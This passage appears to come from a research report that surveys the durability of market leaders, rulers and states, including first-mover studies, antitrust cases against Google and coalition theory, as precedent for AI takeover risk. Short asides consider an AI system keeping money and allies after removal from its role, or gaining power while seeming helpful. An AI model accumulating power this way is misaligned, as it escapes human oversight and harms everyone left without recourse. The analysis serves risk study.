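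He doubted that any single mechanism was responsible. Japanese margarine makers kept launching new varieties, but their market shares hardly moved because competitors immediately copied whatever sold well. Brewers likewise matched each other's new bottles and cans in the late 1970s. But they were slow to respond to a new beer, Asahi Dry, in the 1980s, and its maker rose from fourth place to second. Copying seems to have helped the leaders in margarine and beer packaging stay in front, as it helps the leading yacht in Cabral's comparison.

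### First to market

People easily confuse being first in a market with leading it, especially when judging their own companies. In one large business database, 52 percent of businesses described themselves as pioneers of their market. The database also left out companies that had failed. In studies based on it, pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent, and nearly half were market leaders.

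Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead went through hundreds of old articles and books to find out who had actually sold each product first. The first company to sell personal computers was MITS, for example, and Apple came later. For 36 categories of product, they compared the pioneer with the "early leader", the brand that sold most when the market began to grow quickly:

| | Failed | Average market share in 1990 | Still the leader |
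|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders | 8% | 28% | 53% |

The early leaders entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Being ahead when the market took off was therefore worth much more than being first. Network effects may make it even harder for a pioneer to last. *First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) examined 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival, with exceptions for more radical and technologically intense products.

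This doesn't mean that a company should wait. Golder and Tellis compared every pioneer with only the most successful company in each early market, so the table omits late entrants that failed. Steven Shugan, a marketing professor, added in a 2009 commentary that some late entrants never launch a product because earlier products have improved too much by the time theirs is ready.

The 53 percent figure is probably too high for markets in general. Golder and Tellis took 12 of their categories from a 1983 *Advertising Age* list of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 of which still led. They chose another seven because the pioneer was famous. In the remaining 17 categories, 47 percent of early leaders still led. The *Advertising Age* list is unrepresentative, since 13 of its 25 brands are food or drink. Thompson (2010), in *Golder's historical method in research in marketing*, reports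 that a larger follow-up by Golder contradicted the common belief that market shares are stable over the long term.

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) recorded the leading brands in 125 categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leaders lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product. Food and household brands kept the lead longer than average, while clothing and durable goods brands lost it sooner. An earlier version of the research found that 95 percent of leaders keep their position from one year to the next, according to Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*. If that rate is constant, half of the leaders lose their position in less than 14 years.

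Leaders that lost their position seldom got it back. Of 500 leaders, 330 kept their position, and only 18 of the roughly 170 changes at the top returned a former leader to first place. That is about 11 percent of the changes, though the school gives the figure as 4 percent. Luck alone should have produced more comebacks, because a leader that has only just fallen behind in a random walk has a good chance of moving ahead again. Golder suggests that shops and employees turn their attention to brands that are growing. If so, cumulative advantage protects leaders but also helps whoever overtakes them to stay in front.

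### Quality against network size

Network effects should make leaders in software especially hard to dislodge. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) tested this in *Does Quality Win?* with data from the 1980s and 1990s on 19 markets for personal computer products and services. They measured quality by having two people score reviews in computer magazines, and network size by a product's sales over the previous three years.

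The lead changed often. In spreadsheets, Microsoft's Excel overtook Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. Across all the markets, a smaller brand overtook a larger one in 34 cases. In 30 of them, the smaller brand was already better or had become better that year or shortly before. Network size also helped a brand, but it didn't stop better products from winning. Tellis and his coauthors think this is because some buyers who care mainly about quality move first, and people who want to use whatever their colleagues use then follow.

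The estimated average time at the top, 3.8 years, is misleadingly short. For most of the markets, the figure is the number of years in the data divided by the number of leaders. Word processors had three leaders in 14 years, so the average is 4.7 years. But the third, Microsoft Word, took the lead only in 1993, and the data stop in 1997. The calculation treats its lead as ending that year, though it lasted for decades.

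Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, raised the more basic problem that the sample leaves out any superior product whose maker decided not to launch it because of the leader's network. Microsoft's operating systems, DOS and then Windows, had also dominated for more than 25 years by then without being clearly better than their competitors. Excel was compatible with Lotus, and in the adoption models, compatibility removes most of a leader's network advantage. Excel's success is therefore fairly weak evidence about markets where the leader can keep its product incompatible.

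In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) extended the analysis to American video games from 1995 to 2007. They found that the effects of quality and network size vary over the life of each product generation. A challenger may therefore have a much better chance when a new generation arrives than midway through an old one.

### Has dominance hardened?

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, measured how often a top-four firm in an American industry loses that rank within four years. This has become less common since 2000. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, quoted James Bessen, an economist who studies technology, as saying that the chance had fallen from over 20 percent to around 10 percent. At a constant 20 percent, half of the top firms would have left the top four after about 12 years, and 94 percent after fifty. At 10 percent,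 half would have left after about 26 years, and 27 percent would still be there after fifty.

Leading positions have become about twice as durable, but they are still far from permanent. Turnover had been rising until 2000, according to a summary of the research by Kevin Michel. The recent fall in turnover is less dramatic if it partly reverses an unusually turbulent period.

Bessen and his colleagues attribute most of the change to software that large companies develop for their own use, such as Walmart's inventory systems. The gap in this investment between the top firms and the next tier grew sharply as turnover fell, but the gaps in acquisitions, lobbying and research spending did not change in step with turnover. Bessen (2023) reports that in banking, one of the industries affected, the four-year rate fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s. He thinks financial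 technology start-ups have failed to displace the big banks partly because the banks make it hard for customers to transfer their data.

Software that a company never sells is also difficult to copy. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) reports the related result that slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers can account for most of the signs that American business has become less dynamic. In the rivalry models, slower diffusion means that the follower copies a smaller fraction of the gap in each period.

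Newer work suggests that the largest firms have also become more inventive. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the very largest firms' share of patents combining technologies in new ways fell until about 2000 and has since rebounded sharply. These firms evidently still pursue radical inventions, even though Arrow's replacement effect gives a dominant firm less reason to do so than an outsider has. Since 2001, their new ideas have also spread more relative to those of other firms. This seems at odds with the theory that leaders now keep more of their knowledge to themselves, though the evidence covers only patents, which are public, and not in-house software, which isn't.

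Golder, Irwin and Mitra found the opposite trend, with leading brands lasting much less time in recent periods than in earlier ones. Both results can be true, because a firm that slips from first place to third has lost the lead but is still in the top four. A company can also replace its own leading brand. Procter & Gamble launched Dreft, the first laundry detergent in Golder and Tellis's records, and later Tide, which overtook it. That counts as a change of leader in a study of brands but not in a study of companies.

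### Concentration without a permanent leader

Using a century of data on the sizes of American businesses, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that concentration, the share of assets and sales held by the largest firms, rose persistently. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. It was also larger in industries with more advanced technology and higher fixed costs, as one would expect if increasing returns were the cause.

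Most of the recent debate covers a shorter period. In 2020 David Autor and colleagues linked rising concentration since the 1980s to "superstar" firms, which are more productive than their competitors and attract a growing share of customers. Kwon and colleagues place that increase within a much longer trend, which makes it harder to attribute only to recent causes such as the internet.

Neither result shows that the same firms stay on top. In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon and his coauthors measured the share of the top 1 percent of corporations, which can rise every decade even as the firms in that group change. Word processing had three dominant products in 14 years and was highly concentrated for most of that time. Increasing returns can explain why one product usually dominated, but not why WordStar led in 1985 and Word in 1995.

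Evidence on how long leading firms stay dominant is most relevant to the fear that one misaligned AI system will rule indefinitely. But people could also lose most of their power to AI systems in general, even as one system after another takes the lead. Evidence on market concentration is a better guide to that danger, and it is less reassuring.

Both kinds of evidence depend on where a market begins and ends, which economists dispute. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have a single local grocer, so the largest grocer has 10 percent of national sales. A chain then opens a store in every town and wins half the customers in each. The largest firm's national share rises from 10 to 50 percent, but concentration falls within every town because shoppers now have two stores instead of one.

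Defining product categories causes similar problems. Golder and Tellis treat instant photography as its own market and name a camera from 1864 as its pioneer, 83 years before Polaroid's. With narrower categories, Polaroid would count as a successful pioneer. They acknowledge that any definition is arbitrary, and warn that if categories are narrow enough, every leader can count as a pioneer.

Defining markets narrowly can also hide a company's persistence. Tellis, Yin and Niraj count the replacement of DOS by Windows as a change of leader, although Microsoft owned both. By the end of their data, Microsoft products led at least eight of the 19 markets, including spreadsheets, word processors and web browsers. Other companies had led several of these markets a few years earlier. The data therefore show one company taking over market after market, even as the leading products changed every few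 years. Leading many markets is closer to power in the broad sense than leading one, because Microsoft could use its earnings from one market to enter the next.

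## Why dominant firms fall

Survival statistics show when a leader lost its position but seldom why. Researchers looking for reasons usually start from a company that failed, and after a failure almost any of its habits can look like a mistake. A proposed cause is more convincing if someone has measured it against other possible causes, or if similar firms without that weakness kept their positions.

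### Reluctance to undercut existing sales

The best-known account of decline concerns hard disk drives. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and many leading firms disappeared. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen argued that these firms failed because they listened to their best customers. Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. But its customers made desktop computers and wanted more storage, not a smaller drive that held less, so Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a newer firm, sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. By the time the small drives had improved enough for desktop makers to want them, Seagate was late to the market.

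A simpler explanation is that some of the small drives would have replaced large ones that Seagate was going to sell anyway. Economists call this cannibalization, and it is Arrow's replacement effect in practice. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured how much of the incumbents' delay it explains. He studied the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, when both sizes competed for the same desktop computers. He used buyers' choices to estimate how readily one size replaced the other, and the dates when firms switched, entered or quit to estimate how much switching cost them. He then simulated the industry with one motive removed at a time.

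Cannibalization accounts for at least 57 percent of the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants in the published study, and at least 51 percent in the working version (Igami 2013). In the working version, the gap would have been 59 percent wider if incumbents had not been trying to pre-empt their rivals, and five times as wide without the incumbents' lower costs.

Newcomers may have been better at innovating, even though starting to make the new drives cost them more. In the model's units, it cost an entrant 4.60 and an incumbent 1.99. But an entrant could get back about 4.00 by selling the business, which leaves only about 0.60 as the cost of innovating.

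Igami also assumes that every firm foresees demand correctly, which rules out the misjudgment that Christensen described. His result means that even a firm with perfect foresight could have been late, because it had existing sales to lose. Cannibalization probably mattered less in the earlier change from 14-inch to 8-inch drives, because the two sizes went into different kinds of computer.

Incumbents that were late to adopt a new drive size could still do well. Across all the changes of size, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the new one, typically two years after the entrants. The number of major incumbents making both 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives peaked at seven, and four were left in 1998. The number of entrants peaked at ten and fell to three. Conner, by then a leader in 3.5-inch drives, also took almost the whole market for 2.5-inch drives within a year of entering it.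 In Christensen's account, the move was easy for Conner because its existing customers wanted the smaller drive.

### An organization fitted to the old product

A company can adopt the new product promptly and still fail at it. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studies changes in how a product's parts fit together when the parts themselves stay much the same. Engineers who have worked on a product for years know which parts affect each other, and their company usually organizes its teams around those connections. If the connections change, the teams may no longer discuss the interactions that now matter. Because each part still looks familiar, the problem is hard to notice and correct.

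The evidence comes from the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In the early 1970s Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer. Contact damages the mask, so manufacturers began to leave a tiny gap. The new machines, called proximity aligners, used mostly the same parts, but keeping the gap exact depended on how several parts worked together.

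Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a contact aligner with a gap. When customers complained about the results, the company blamed the customers' methods. Its engineers examined a much better machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the business in 1981. Fear of cannibalizing its own sales does not easily explain this failure, since Kasper was already selling a proximity machine. But Henderson and Clark relied heavily on interviews with people who already knew the outcome, and they studied only one industry.

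A company can sometimes escape its old habits by setting up a separate team. IBM did this for its first PC, which a small group in Florida designed in about a year, outside the company's usual procedures. The group saved time by relying on Intel and Microsoft, but IBM later lost control of the standard as a result.

### Lost knowledge and staff turnover

Firms can lose experience as well as gain it. *Learning and Forgetting*, by Benkard, measured this loss using Lockheed's records of the labor used to build its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. At first, the labor needed per plane fell, as the theory of learning by doing predicts. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, but after that the hours per plane began to rise.

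Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. It laid off workers when orders fell, and often could not get the same people back when orders recovered. The union contract made the loss of experience worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs as they opened up and take junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs. A single vacancy could lead to as many as ten changes of position. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained only 61 percent of its production experience from one year to the next.

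At that rate, about 4 percent a month, an old lead is soon worth very little. A factory with constant output never accumulates more than about 25 months' worth of experience. A new rival with the same output has 62 percent as much experience as the older firm after two years and 91 percent after five. On Benkard's learning curve, the rival needs about 35 percent more labor per plane after two years but only 6 percent more after five. The older firm can stay well ahead only by building more planes than the rival.

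Other economists think Benkard overestimated forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The three found that strikes raised costs only slightly and briefly. Once they accounted for strikes, missing parts and similar disruptions, forgetting mattered much less. However, they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Strikes are also a weak test of forgetting, because supervisors keep working and most strikers return.

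Lockheed was never dominant in this market either. It faced fierce competition from a very similar plane, the DC-10, and lost several billion dollars on the L-1011. The case is good evidence that companies can lose knowledge, but it does little to show that dominant firms fall this way.

### The costs of size

The head of a large company has to delegate. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modeled how much of the head's intention is lost as instructions pass down a hierarchy. If each manager directs ten people, and each level carries out 90 percent of what the level above intended, 1,000 workers three levels down carry out 73 percent of the original intention (0.9³). A million workers, six levels down, carry out 53 percent (0.9⁶).

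Each tenfold increase in a company's size reduces its effectiveness per worker by only a tenth. If growth were otherwise proportional to size, this loss would lower the growth exponent from 1 to about 0.95, so larger companies would grow slightly more slowly in percentage terms. But a company with an exponent of 1.2 would still pull away from its rivals.

Hierarchy also affects which ideas survive, as Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986. If three managers at a large company must all approve a project, and each approves 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, then 51 percent of good projects and less than 1 percent of bad ones get through. If an inventor instead needs approval from only one of three equally careful investors, 99 percent of good projects and 49 percent of bad ones get funded. The large company wastes less money on bad projects, but it misses far more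 good ones than newcomers do as a group.

People also misreport information to their superiors. Nokia sold roughly four in ten of the world's mobile phones in 2008, but five years later it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. For a 2016 study of the collapse, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy conducted 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts. They concluded that middle managers exaggerated how advanced the company's new software was because they were afraid of their bosses. Top managers believed them and made promises that the engineers couldn't keep. Nokia's aims were also divided, because teams working on two operating systems competed for people and money.

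These interviews call for some caution, because people who have lost may be quick to blame their bosses. Samsung, which overtook Nokia in 2012, was an even larger company and had a reputation for strict hierarchy. The long rise in corporate concentration also suggests that the disadvantages of size don't usually outweigh the advantages.

### A technology that makes the old advantage irrelevant

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 even though it had invested heavily in digital photography. People often blame its decline on reluctance to replace film, and the company was slow to do so after one of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975. But it later made the investment, and in 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

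Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, later argued that the technology itself was the main problem. Color film was hard to make because factories had to coat a fast-moving sheet of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, and very few companies could do it well. Kodak also earned money from every picture, because customers kept buying film and prints. Digital cameras were much easier to make, since a manufacturer could buy the main components from suppliers. Dozens of electronics companies entered the market, and once customers had a camera, another picture cost them nothing. Kodak could lead this market and still earn far less than it had from film. Phones then replaced most cheap digital cameras.

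Meanwhile, the economies of scale that had protected Kodak began to work against it, because increasing returns can speed up a firm's fall as well as its rise. Suppose a film factory costs $1 billion a year to run, however much it makes. That adds $1 to the cost of each roll if the factory makes a billion rolls a year, but $10 if it makes 100 million. As customers leave, each roll becomes more expensive to make, which gives the remaining customers another reason to leave.

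A new technology doesn't always destroy all of a dominant firm's advantage. Mary Tripsas's 1997 history of typesetting machines covers their change from casting metal type to photographic and then digital methods. Newcomers often built better machines, but Mergenthaler Linotype survived each change, partly because printers still wanted its library of typefaces, which competitors could not easily supply.

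### Outside force

Governments have also broken up dominant firms or restricted what they can do. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, which became 34 separate companies. Standard's dominance was already fading by then. Its share of American oil refining had fallen from about 90 percent at its height to around 65 percent, largely because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had supplied rivals.

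AT&T fell even though the law had protected its telephone monopoly for decades. The government sued in 1974, and ten years later AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. It kept the long-distance business, but its share of that market fell from about 90 percent to less than two-thirds within a decade. In 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

An earlier settlement with AT&T is better evidence of what intervention can do. In 1956 the company agreed to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and three coauthors (2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but only outside telecommunications. Within that industry AT&T could still exclude competitors, so access to its inventions did those competitors little good. Sharing a leader's knowledge may not threaten its position if it still controls access to its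 customers.

A judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in 2000. An appeals court canceled the order the following year but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and the case ended with limits on the company's conduct instead of a breakup. Windows still led on desktop computers two decades later. Microsoft failed to repeat its success in phones, but it might have failed there even without the lawsuit.

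The government's case against Google concerns a compounding advantage in internet search. According to the Department of Justice's appeal brief (2026), the trial court found that a search engine uses data from its users to improve its results. Better results attract more users, which brings in advertising revenue that the company can use to buy more users. By 2020 Google had nearly 90 percent of American searches. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

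Google also paid to keep its lead. In 2021 it spent $26.3 billion on agreements that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones, almost four times all its other search costs. These agreements covered about half of American searches. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally used them to maintain its monopoly. Mulholland (2026) disputes the ruling on Google's behalf in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, arguing that people use Google because they want to. That may be true of most users, but Google would have had little reason to pay so much if it had been sure of it.

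In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors. Fortune (2025) quotes his view that this would "narrow the scale gap" created by the agreements. He also required Google to supply competitors with search results and ads for five years. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for default status. Phone and browser companies can now change their default every year, though Mehta acknowledged that they will be inclined to keep Google because it can pay more. He left open the possibility of banning the payments later.

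These remedies have been slow to reach anyone. In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and related orders during its appeal. In May he refused for now, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do (MLex, 2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is about to receive the data. The government has also appealed, seeking the ban on payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the lawsuit began.

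In a separate case about advertising technology, another judge found that Google had broken the law but declined in September 2026 to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both courts let Google keep its competitive weapons. His organization had filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three recent failed attempts to break up major American technology companies. Courts can break up a dominant company, but they have become reluctant to do so.

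### How incumbents stay in front

Some leaders avoid decline by buying their challengers. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, and in 2025 a court rejected the government's attempt to undo the purchase. A buyer may also want to stop a product from reaching the market. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) found that pharmaceutical companies were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it would compete with one of their own. They estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a competing drug.

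Mergers can concentrate an industry that once seemed impossible to dominate. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that the disk-drive business, whose leaders changed constantly, shrank from a dozen global companies to three in 20 years. Blocking mergers preserves competition, but it also makes companies less valuable to owners who might want to sell, which can discourage investment. Igami and Uetake concluded that regulators should stop mergers once five or fewer firms remain. Another summary by Igami puts the threshold at three, so the result is evidently very sensitive to small changes in the model.

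A leader can also pre-empt its challengers. In the working version of Igami's paper on the disk-drive industry, incumbents were most likely to adopt the new drive size just before demand took off, when their estimated chance of adopting was 37 percent in a year. That chance then fell to 1 percent, because a dozen firms were already making the new drives and another could not expect to profit. Google discouraged entry differently, by paying Apple, which received $20 billion in 2022. Judge Mehta found that such payments had helped keep Apple from launching its own search engine.

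Other companies move their money and skills into a new market. Fujifilm depended on photographic film for most of its profit around 2000, but it used its knowledge of chemicals and thin coatings to make materials for flat screens, and later medicines and skin creams. Apple let the iPhone replace the iPod, which had been one of its most important products. A company that does this may survive without dominating any market. Fujifilm prospered, but it could not have preserved the value of its lead in film.

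The six causes of decline have different origins, which affects whether an AI system would share them:

1. Reluctance to undercut existing sales comes from technical change combined with the profits from the old product. A perfectly organized company would feel it too.
2. An organization fitted to the old product is a problem of human organization, though it may do no harm until the technology changes.
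3. Lost knowledge comes from human organization, because people forget, retire and change jobs.
4. The costs of size also come from human organization. Managers know different things, want different things and can mislead each other.
5. Loss of the old advantage's value comes from technical change, and better management cannot always prevent it.
6. Outside force comes from other people's power to intervene, and it works only if they are willing to act and the leader is unable to stop them.

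## Rulers, states and coalitions

A court can break up a company because the company cannot dismiss the judges, whereas a head of government can sometimes dismiss them and may also command the army and the police. Rulers and states are therefore closer precedents than firms for the kind of power an AI system might hold.

### Rewriting the rules

Pierson argues that increasing returns are widespread in politics and often harder to reverse than in markets. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, but changing a bad government usually requires persuading many people to act, and each of them will want to know whether the others will join in. Parties and institutions are also hard to start, and once they exist, people build their careers and plans around them.

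Political authority is another source of increasing returns, because people who have it can use it to change the rules in their own favor. This has no counterpart in Arthur's model, where nobody owns the competing technologies. A party with a narrow majority might redraw electoral districts so that the same votes bring it more seats, then use those seats to appoint friendly election officials. Eventually its opponents may stop contesting elections they expect to lose. The party then no longer has to use its advantage openly, so the advantage is hard to see.

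Pierson gives several reasons why politics is slow to correct itself. Dissatisfied citizens can't switch to a rival government the way customers switch companies. It is hard to tell which policy caused a failure, and politicians who fix a long-term problem bear the burden now while their successors get the benefit. Constitutions are also difficult to amend, often on purpose. This difficulty can also constrain rulers, because politicians who expect to lose office someday may write rules that bind their successors, even if the same rules bind them too.

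Much of Pierson's evidence concerns organizations and institutions, which can outlast their leaders. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least 50 years, and 10 were still above it at the end of the twentieth century.

Term limits show more directly whether rulers can rewrite the rules. *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2024) reports that ten African leaders had been in power for 18 years or longer, and that all of them had evaded term limits or governed countries without any. In an earlier count by the center, leaders who had evaded term limits had been in power for an average of 21 years, compared with less than four years for leaders in countries with a two-term limit. These comparisons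 are partly true by definition, since a president who obeys a two-term limit cannot stay for 18 years.

The National Interest's *Presidential Term Limits and Africa* counts at least 30 African presidents who tried to stay past their term limits after 2000, of whom 20 succeeded. Presidents who expected to fail may never have tried, so the limits probably restrained more than the ten who failed. Force also seems to help leaders stay. Of 14 leaders who evaded term limits in the Africa Center's newer count, ten had come to power through a coup, a civil conflict or military support.

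### Power without office

A group can lose its formal authority and still get the policies it wants. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a country with a small landowning elite and many citizens. Democracy gives the citizens formal power. The elite can respond by spending more on informal power, for example by bribing politicians or paying armed gangs. Each citizen has less reason to do the same, because one contribution among so many hardly matters.

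Suppose each unit of spending gives the elite one unit of power. Without democracy, the elite spends 30 units, because a 31st would improve its chances of getting its way too little to be worth the cost. Democracy then gives the citizens an advantage of 20 units of power. The elite's first 20 units of spending now only cancel that advantage, so at 50 it faces the same choice it used to face at 30. It therefore spends 50 and gets its way as often as before, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

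The result depends on the elite being able to buy more power at the same price. If democracy limits what the elite can do, the change of rules does matter, and whichever side holds power now is more likely to hold it later. In another version of the model, democracy survives but the elite still controls economic policy.

One historical example of the model is the American South. Former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but white landowners kept a poorly paid Black workforce through violence and restrictive laws, and southern states later took the vote away from most Black citizens. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the landowners' success could have other explanations. The model suggests that removing an AI system from its official role might achieve little if the system kept its money and allies.

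### Do rulers become safer with time?

In *Time and Power in Africa*, Bienen and van de Walle (1989) found that an African leader's risk of losing power fell the longer the leader had ruled. Time in office predicted survival better than anything else they measured about the leader or the country. Publicly traded companies do not show this pattern.

Rulers' risk of losing office may fall over time because they accumulate power as they appoint loyal officers and get rid of rivals. The average risk could also fall because weak rulers lose office early. Suppose half of new rulers have a 30 percent chance of losing office each year and the other half a 5 percent chance. The average risk is 17.5 percent in the first year. After ten years almost all the weak rulers have gone, and the average is about 6 percent, although no individual ruler's risk has changed. Bienen and van de Walle found that leaders'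 characteristics made little difference, which counts against this second explanation, but only for the characteristics they could measure.

Their data also come from a period when most African leaders who lost power lost it through coups, assassinations or other violence. Since 1990, most of those who left office have resigned, often at the end of their term, or lost an election. Even the most secure ruler also eventually dies, but an AI system might not.

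### How long states last

States outlive their rulers, but they don't seem to become safer as they age. Samuel Arbesman (2011) found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The average empire lasted about 220 years. At a constant risk, half of all empires would be gone after about 150 years, and 1 percent would reach a thousand. Companies follow the same pattern but disappear about 15 times faster.

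A later study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, examined a larger set of 324 premodern states. It found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then leveled off, and some states lasted for millennia. According to Resilience, a second database of 291 societies gave similar results.

The early rise in risk is hard to explain by differences between states. If some states were simply weaker, they would disappear first and the average risk would fall, as in the example of the rulers. Something must have made many states more fragile as they aged. The leveling off is more ambiguous, because the states that survived that long may have been sturdy from the start.

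Tim Kohler, an archaeologist quoted in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society. The researchers have not established which internal conditions make a society vulnerable. They also list coups among the causes of a state's end, although the same class may go on ruling after a coup.

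### Coalitions against the strongest

States can also fall because others combine against them. Balance-of-power theory holds that when one state threatens to dominate, the others form alliances or build up their own forces to stop it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1993 that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so for centuries. The theory fits modern Europe fairly well, since coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler.

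Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested it on eight cases from elsewhere or from earlier periods, including ancient India, China and the Middle East. One state repeatedly came to dominate. According to a reader's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book's overall conclusion is that balancing played a role only about half of the time.

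Eight case studies are too few to give a precise success rate, and the editors count a system as dominated when one state controls most of it, even if some rivals remain. Still, the results count against the idea that a coalition will reliably form. A review essay on this and three other books, summarized in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concludes that the evidence rules out the strong versions of balance-of-power theory but may leave room for a weak one.

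The United States is the most recent test. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no alliance formed to match American military power. Some scholars described other countries' diplomatic attempts to restrain the United States as "soft balancing", but critics considered them ordinary diplomatic friction. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the United States was still far ahead of every other country. *The End of the American Era*, a reply from the University of Maryland, agreed that the United States was the most powerful country but denied that it was the only great power.

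Walt has long argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), he thinks the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. If he is right, an AI system that seemed helpful could gain a great deal of power before anyone organized against it.

### A reason to act early

A state that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to act even without allies. In principle, both sides could always do better with a deal, because war destroys wealth they could have shared. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that they may fight anyway because the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger.

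Suppose the winner of a war would gain income worth 80 in the long run, whether the war came this year or next. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 48 to it. Next year its chance will be 20 percent, and fighting will be worth only 16. The rising state can hand over at most this year's income, which is 10. It can promise more for later, but by then the declining state won't be able to enforce a promise worth more than 16. Waiting is therefore worth at most 26, so the declining state attacks now.

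Whether war breaks out depends on the speed of the change. If the declining state's chance fell by only 4 percentage points a year, it would lose 3.2 by waiting a year, which the rising state could easily make up. After ten years its chance would be down to the same 20 percent, without a war. In this example, only a fall of more than 12.5 points in a single year leads to war, because 12.5 percent of 80 is 10. Rivals resist a lead that visibly compounds fast, but a leader willing to grow more slowly may be able to buy them off.

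The same problem arises inside countries. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, applies it to coups, using an earlier model by Acemoglu and Robinson. During a recession, a government of the poor may promise the rich low taxes to prevent a coup. But the rich know that once the economy recovers, they will no longer be able to threaten a coup and the government will raise taxes, so they seize power while they can.

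Powell acknowledges that the theory seems to require very large shifts in power, and that a declining state could offset some of its losses by spending more on arms. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem. In Powell's simplest model the winner eliminates the loser, but many wars end with both sides surviving and no better able to trust each other.

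### Why resistance fails

Even when everyone would benefit from stopping a rising power, each state would prefer the others to do it. Suppose five states would each lose 100 if the rising power took over. Each state that joins a coalition raises the chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points, but loses 30 by joining. Each additional member is therefore worth 100 to the five states together, but a state gains only 20 from its own joining, which is less than the 30 it loses, so none of them joins.

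The rising power can make this worse by offering some rivals a share of the gains, bribing officials and setting factions against each other, as Kaufman and colleagues describe. States may also disagree about which power is the real danger, and weakening one may help another to dominate. If a state wants to copy the leader's more effective army or tax system, powerful people at home may block the reform because they would lose by it.

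A large part of the trouble in the 1930s was that Britain and France were late to recognize Hitler's aims. They made one concession after another to Germany, partly because they did not know how much he wanted. Soon after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the British official Alexander Cadogan thought this might or might not be the first step in an eastward expansion. In late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. By then the concessions had made Germany stronger. The Munich agreement, for example, had given it Czechoslovakia's border fortifications.

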